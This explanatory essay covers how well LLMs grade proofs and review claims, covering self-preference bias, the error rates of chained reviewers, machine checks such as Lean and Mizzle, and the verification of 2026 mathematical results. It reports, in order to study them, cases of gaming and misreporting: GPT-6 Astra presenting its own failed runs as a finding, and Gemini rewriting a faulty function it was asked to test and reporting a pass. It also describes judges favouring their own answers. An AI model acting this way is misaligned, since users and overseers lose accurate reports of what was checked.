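A grader that gives only two verdicts can't rank the proofs it accepts, which helps explain its poor result. ProofGrader came close to the human graders. But the best available proof still averaged well under 7, so the best of 16 proofs may still be unsound, and whoever receives it has to check whether it is correct.

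In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked each of the 48 resulting solutions. They gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert marks that well.

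The most successful method made a model argue for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge which argument was fairest. This improved agreement with the experts by 26.4% over ProofGrader. A user could similarly ask a model for the best arguments that a program does and doesn't deadlock, then compare them.

The experiment is a limited guide to everyday use for two reasons. Its errors were planted, and these may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make themselves. In one of its two settings, the grader also received a correct solution and a marking scheme, which a person with a new conjecture doesn't have. In the other, the grader received only the problem and the proof, as in most real requests.

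Automated review can still be useful without being as good as an expert. OSVerify's objections to the GPT-6 Pro proof, described in the recorded cases, are an example. If a reviewer flags a specific step as faulty, a mathematician can check that step, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking.

Narrow questions also help. In BrokenArXiv, the benchmark of false statements, the judging model only has to check whether a reply claims to prove something already known to be false, which doesn't require following difficult mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues compared its decisions with a person's on 100 replies, and the two agreed on 95. In three of the five disagreements, the person was wrong. The narrow judges in IneqMath were weaker, but they had to examine the reasoning itself.

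### When the reviewer prefers its own answer

A model may also rate its own work too highly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a November test of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra failed to notice its own mistake. It ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

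Hiding who wrote each answer does little to correct a model's preference for its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%. Judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, so using another model from the same family as the judge is a poor safeguard.

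In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for bias toward their own output. Greater ability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Much of this apparent favouritism may not be real in mathematics. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared each judge's preference for its own answers with a baseline from similarly capable models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, accounting for this baseline removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, seven of the 11 judges still clearly preferred their own answers.

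The mathematics result suggests that a judge often approves its own wrong answer because the problem is too hard for it, and would approve a similar wrong answer from another model. So replacing the judge with another model of similar ability may not help on the hardest problems.

A discussion of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains why a second copy of a model tends to approve the first copy's answer. The reviewer in effect answers the question itself and compares the results. Two copies of one model are more likely to reach the same answer, right or wrong, than two different models are. Similarly, one person answering on two different days would be more likely to give the same answer than two different people would.

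### The errors that two reviewers share

The effect of these shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly rejects 10% of the sound ones. It therefore accepts 4 wrong claims and 72 sound ones, so 5.3% of the accepted claims are wrong. In general, if the reviewer catches a share s of the wrong claims and rejects a share f of the sound ones,

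wrong : sound after review = (wrong : sound before review) × (1 − s)/(1 − f).

Here that is 20/80 × 0.2/0.9 = 4/72. A second reviewer with the same rates then examines the 76 accepted claims.

| Review | Wrong claims accepted | Sound claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One reviewer | 4 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.8 | 64.8 | 1.2% |
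| Two reviewers that make identical mistakes | 4 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Two reviewers that miss the same errors but reject different sound claims | 4 | 64.8 | 5.8% |

In the last row, the second review removes none of the errors and rejects additional sound claims, so the share of wrong claims among those left rises slightly.

The four remaining errors are probably harder to catch than average, because the first reviewer missed them. Independence is therefore a strong assumption, since it means that the second reviewer is as likely to catch these four as any of the original 20. If the second reviewer catches only half of them and still rejects 10% of the sound claims, 3.0% of the accepted claims are wrong.

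The catch rate matters even more. A reviewer that caught only 13% of the wrong claims, the rate for general questions in KatanaLarp's test, would miss more than 17 of the 20. Even if it never rejected a sound claim, about 18% of the claims it accepted would be wrong.

These figures also assume that the user discards every rejected claim. If the model revises the rejected claims instead, it can turn a correct claim into a wrong one. The first reviewer rejects eight correct claims. If the model makes half of them wrong in revision, it adds four wrong claims, as many as the reviewer let through.

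As models improve, a larger share of a reviewer's objections will be mistaken, as with retractions. If 20 of 100 claims are wrong, the reviewer rejects 16 wrong and 8 sound ones, so a third of its objections are mistaken. If only 5 are wrong, it rejects 4 wrong and 9.5 sound ones on average, so about 70% of its objections are mistaken. A user who automatically trusted the reviewer over the model would discard more than twice as many sound claims as wrong ones.

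A team can measure whether two reviewers share blind spots by giving both the same set of claims known to be false, then counting how many each misses and how many both miss. If each misses 20% and their errors are independent, about 4% of the claims will get past both. If nearly 20% get past both, the second reviewer catches almost nothing that the first missed.

People can share blind spots too. Concurrency experts reviewed Lee's program, but it still deadlocked four years later. A set of known-false claims for testing reviewers of lock code should therefore include cases that mislead people as well as models, such as the guard lock released too early and the three threads in a ring.

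## Checking by machine

Good writing can cause reviewers to miss an error in an argument, but it has no effect on software that runs the code or checks every line of a proof. However, machine checks differ a great deal in what they establish, and for most of them a failure is more conclusive than a pass.

| Check | What a failure establishes | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | the program can go wrong | these runs did not go wrong |
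| Searching numerically for a counterexample | the inequality is false | this search found no counterexample |
| Model checking within bounds | the modelled program can go wrong | it can't go wrong within those bounds |
| Machine-checked proof | this attempt at a proof doesn't work | the formal statement is true |

A failed proof attempt is weak evidence against a claim, because a different proof may succeed. But when there are infinitely many cases, only a proof can cover them all.

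### Tests that hardly ever fail

*Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) gives a small example of a bug that tests rarely catch. Several threads share a list. To add an item, a thread reads the list, builds a longer one, and installs it only if the shared list is still the one it read. The faulty version reads the list again and compares the shared list with that second reading, so it misses changes made since the first. If two threads both read the empty list before either installs a new one, one item disappears, much like the lost bank deposit. On an eight-core machine, the test program often ran more than a thousand times before it failed.

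A bug in Saturn, a library for the language OCaml, appeared in about one run in 20,000, even with a script written to trigger it. If the runs are independent, a thousand of them have about a 5% chance of triggering the bug at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 60,000 runs.

Extra runs don't help if the program's settings prevent the failure. Moine and colleagues ran 34 programs, each with a known data race, 100 times each under ThreadSanitizer, a tool that checks running programs for such races. It detected 31 of the races. In one program it missed, two iterations of a loop wrote to the same memory, but the library's default setting ran both on a single thread, one after the other. The program could pass every test under that setting and then fail when someone changed it to make the program faster.

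### Searching for numbers that break an inequality

A numerical search for counterexamples can be random or guided. For the false claim that a + b ≥ 2.001√(ab), picking a and b at random between 0 and 1 gives a counterexample about 6% of the time, so a few dozen tries are usually enough. If the constant is 2.000001, the rate falls to 0.2%.

A guided search starts from any positive a and b and repeatedly changes them in whichever direction lowers (a + b)/√(ab). It ends up very close to a = b, where the ratio is 2, so it quickly shows that even 2.000001 is too large to be a lower bound.

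Harder expressions can have several low points, and the search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. It may also never leave its starting point. In Shapiro's sum for 14 numbers, the slope is zero in every direction when all the numbers are equal, so a search that begins there stays at a sum of exactly 7.

A candidate counterexample also needs an exact check. The 14 numbers that refute Shapiro's inequality give a sum only about 0.000005 below 7, and rounding each fraction to five decimal places could introduce a larger error. Since the numbers are whole, a computer can add the fractions exactly.

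### Exploring every state within bounds

Model checkers can cover all the interleavings of a small program without listing them, because many different orders lead to the same state. In the two-thread bank program, the number of steps each thread has completed determines which locks are free. Each thread can complete zero to four steps, which gives 25 combinations. The locks make six unreachable. One of the other 19 is a deadlock, where each thread has completed one step and neither can take another.

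The work saved by checking states instead of orders grows quickly with the length of the program. Two threads of a hundred steps each can run in about 10⁵⁹ orders, but they have at most 101² = 10,201 combinations of positions. Variables add to the number of states, because a state also includes their values. Model checkers therefore often limit the number of threads, the number of loop repetitions or the search depth, as Java Pathfinder did in the CONCUR test.

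A program may pass a check solely because of the checker's limit. For example, a checker limited to two threads would correctly pass every pair of threads in the three-thread ring, even though all three together can deadlock.

*CIR+CVN* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) combines a language model with an exhaustive search of this kind. The model turns a description in ordinary language into a program skeleton that names every lock and shared variable, records which lock protects which variable, and lists each thread's synchronization steps. Software checks the skeleton against 61 rules and translates it into a Petri net.

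A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each event takes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others, and it can happen only if the tokens it takes are there. A token represents a free lock. Taking the lock removes the token, and releasing the lock puts it back. If the threads have not finished and no event can happen, the program has deadlocked.

When the search finds a failure, it returns the sequence of steps to the model, which revises the skeleton. This repeats for up to five rounds by default. In the paper's main example, one thread waits for a signal from another. If the second thread sends the signal before the first starts waiting, the signal is lost and the first thread waits forever. The search finds this failure even though there is no loop of locks.

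A repair can also remove a bug by removing useful behaviour. For example, a program that never sends a signal can't lose one, but it also can't wake a waiting thread. Zhang and Liu therefore ask the user to list outcomes that must remain possible, and their software rejects any repair that makes one of them unreachable.

They evaluated the method on nine common patterns of threaded code. It checks only the skeleton that the model wrote, not existing source code, in which one lock can appear under several names. A pass does not establish that a program later written from the skeleton is safe. The method also cannot directly determine whether finished code that a user pastes into a chat can deadlock.

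### Two short certificates

Some universal claims have a proof so short that a reader can check it without knowing how anyone found it. Such a proof is often called a certificate.

The first certificate puts the earlier argument for numbered locks into symbols. Suppose every thread takes its locks in rising order, but n threads form a cycle of waiting. Let hᵢ be the number of the lock that thread i holds and the previous thread in the cycle wants. Thread 1 holds h₁ and is requesting h₂, so h₁ < h₂, and the same is true all the way round to the last thread, which holds hₙ and is requesting h₁. Therefore

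h₁ < h₂ < … < hₙ < h₁,

which is impossible, since no number is less than itself. With n = 1, the argument also rules out a thread that waits for a lock it already holds, the fault in Johal's printed code.

To use the certificate, a reader checks that each lock a thread requests has a higher number than every lock the thread already holds. In the ring, where A, B and C are numbered 1, 2 and 3, thread 3 fails the check because it requests A while holding C.

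The certificate excludes only cycles in which every thread is waiting for a lock. A program in Sulzmann's paper follows the numbering rule and deadlocks anyway:

| Step | Main thread | Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take lock 2 | take lock 1 | take lock 1 |
| 2 | start thread B and wait for it to finish | take lock 2 | release lock 1 |
| 3 | release lock 2 | release both | |

Thread A takes lock 1, and the main thread takes lock 2 and starts thread B. Thread B now waits for lock 1, thread A waits for lock 2, and the main thread waits for thread B to finish. No thread takes locks out of order, but the proof did not account for one thread waiting for another to finish.

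Conventional deadlock tools can miss this deadlock too. For each lock request, they record a lock set, the locks that the requesting thread itself holds. Thread B holds nothing when it requests lock 1, so the tool SPDOffline finds no loop. The same limitation causes false alarms. If the main thread holds a guard lock while it waits for thread B, the guard protects thread B's work but isn't in thread B's lock set. The tool DIRK then reports a deadlock that can't happen.

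The second certificate is an identity:

a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca = ½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²].

Multiplying out the squares on the right gives 2a² + 2b² + 2c² − 2ab − 2bc − 2ca, and half of that is the left side. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so the left side isn't either. It is zero only when a, b and c are all equal. This check needs only school algebra, even though finding the right squares may take ingenuity.

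Some true inequalities have no certificate of this form. The expression x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y² is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least x²y² by the AM-GM inequality. But the expression is not a sum of squares of polynomials.

A computer can still, in principle, settle any polynomial inequality over the real numbers. Alfred Tarski published a procedure for this in 1948. A later method cuts the space of possible values into regions where none of the polynomials changes sign, then tests one point in each region. In the worst case, the computation required grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for n variables, which is 256 for three variables and about 18 quintillion for six. Many inequalities are far easier than the worst case, but Shapiro's question for 14 numbers has 14 variables.

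The procedure also requires a fixed number of variables. It could in principle decide Shapiro's inequality for n = 12 or n = 14, but not for every n at once, because that is not a single polynomial statement. It doesn't cover the function in the January blog post either, because that function contains exponentials.

### Formal proofs and reports of bugs

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. A person could do this on paper in theory, but the number of steps makes a computer the practical choice. In the proof assistant Lean, the inequality from the second certificate can look like this:

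```
theorem never_negative (a b c : ℝ) :
    0 ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 - a*b - b*c - c*a := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The first two lines state the theorem for all real numbers a, b and c. The third calls a procedure that looks for a proof, and gives it the fact that each of the three squares is non-negative. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks proofs, then verifies the proof the procedure finds. The kernel performs the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the third line.

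Proof assistants can also confirm that a bug is real. Developers now receive so many false bug reports from language models that some projects, including curl, have announced that they are closing their bug bounty programs. Moine and colleagues developed Mizzle to filter these out by requiring a formal proof with every report. The model has to choose an interleaving and show step by step that it leads to a bad state, and the proof assistant Rocq checks each step.

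Moine and colleagues proved that a bug has a proof in their system, Mizzle, if and only if the bug can happen. This result applies to their mathematical model of OCaml, which leaves out some of the language and assumes sequential consistency.

They tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 programs with data races and 23 faulty data structures, three times each. In every run, it proved that the bug existed, at an average cost of 43 cents for a race and 71 cents for a data structure. The races included the one that the library's default setting had hidden from ThreadSanitizer. Claude could prove that race because the proof relied on a description of what the library allows, rather than on the library's current settings.

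These results show that proving known bugs takes few resources, but they don't measure how well the model finds bugs, because Moine and colleagues gave it only faulty programs and told it that each one was faulty. In a separate trial, an agent searched Saturn for bugs and proved two that nobody had reported, including the one that appears in one run in 20,000.

Mizzle currently covers three kinds of bug, and deadlock is not one of them, although users can define others. More importantly, a missing proof does not show that a program is safe, since the model may have failed to find the bug. Mizzle prevents false alarms, but it would not have prevented the false assurance in the Cursor post.

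In the study of Rust operating systems by Li and colleagues, with its nine confirmed defects, the roles were the other way round: the static analyser proposed the deadlocks and GPT-5.6 Sol judged them. The last step was therefore a model's opinion, and the mistakes were in its reasoning:

- **Four false alarms:** The loops of locks existed, but the code ran only while the system was starting up, on one processor core and with interrupts off. Nothing else could run at the wrong moment.
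- **One miss:** A program error could occur while the code held a lock, and the error handler would then request the same lock. The model dismissed this deadlock because interrupts were off, but the handler runs whether or not they are.

The analyser can't always tell whether two pieces of code use the same lock, which causes false alarms. People also have to label the functions that take locks or respond to interrupts, with 7 to 27 labels per system, and a missing label can hide a deadlock. LockBud, an existing tool that does not account for interrupts, did much worse. None of its 22 reports on the three systems it could analyse was a real deadlock.

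### When the proved statement is not the intended one

A proof assistant checks a formal statement, which may differ from what the user meant. In the Lean example above, replacing ℝ with ℕ makes the statement about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on instead of real numbers. Lean's subtraction for these numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Every result is at least 0, so Lean would accept even 0 ≤ a − b for any a and b. The original theorem would still be true, but it would no longer express the intended inequality.

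The same can happen with programs. The statement "whenever a transfer finishes, the total amount of money is unchanged" is true of the bank program, and a proof assistant could verify it. But it covers only transfers that finish, and a deadlocked transfer never does. A user could easily mistake a proof of this statement for a proof that the transfer code works.

In some published AI proofs, the formal statement is weaker than the claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on Xena, reviews what such code establishes. According to a passage theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, 290 theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not include a statement of the paper's main theorem.

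One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture. Buzzard considers even that corollary impressive, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the paper's main theorem. But a reader who sees that the paper comes with Lean code could wrongly assume that Lean has checked the whole paper.

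A model can also change the program it is supposed to check. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting function. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, tested the new version and reported that it passed. A proof about the rewritten function would have been just as useless for checking the original. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that models do something similar in mathematics when they replace a problem with an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent.

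Users can catch some of these substitutions by trying the method on a case with a known answer. The bank program can deadlock, so if the same procedure proves that it can't, the formal statement or the translation of the code is wrong. For an inequality, a user can check that the formal version covers the intended domain and then change the constant to one known to be too large. If the proof still succeeds, the formal statement is wrong.

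### Three points and 17 million lines

Two results from 2026 required very different work to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn each point (x, y, z) into another point. The slopes of such a map are used to calculate its Jacobian determinant. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

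In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The map has three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

It sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can recover the starting point from the result. Readers can check this by hand. At the second point xy is −3/2, and the first coordinate is

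(−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

The other two coordinates come to zero. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also goes to the same place.

The check must also show that the determinant is −2 at every point. Because the determinant is a polynomial, multiplying it out once is enough. Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) calls this an "extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. The determinant could have had degree 18, and so up to 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which have to be zero. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the example in the proof assistant Isabelle on the day it was announced (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The conjecture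 is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and is still open in two.

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Checking a few points can't prove it. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days.

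The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. They did so without reading all of it, by confirming four things:

1. **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
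3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The statement also predates the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described a formal version of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work for Mathlib, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit what Claude proved.

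Using several checkers guards against faults in Lean itself, which had such a bug earlier in 2026. Two of the checkers have a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an exported file that contains only the proof, so hidden instructions in the source code could not interfere with them.

A library may also assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean lets an author add axioms, and a suitable axiom can make a theorem easy to prove. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) checked for this and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, but acceptance of the proof depended on the independent checkers.

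Although the proof is long, people only have to check the statement of the hypothesis and the definitions it uses, which are short.
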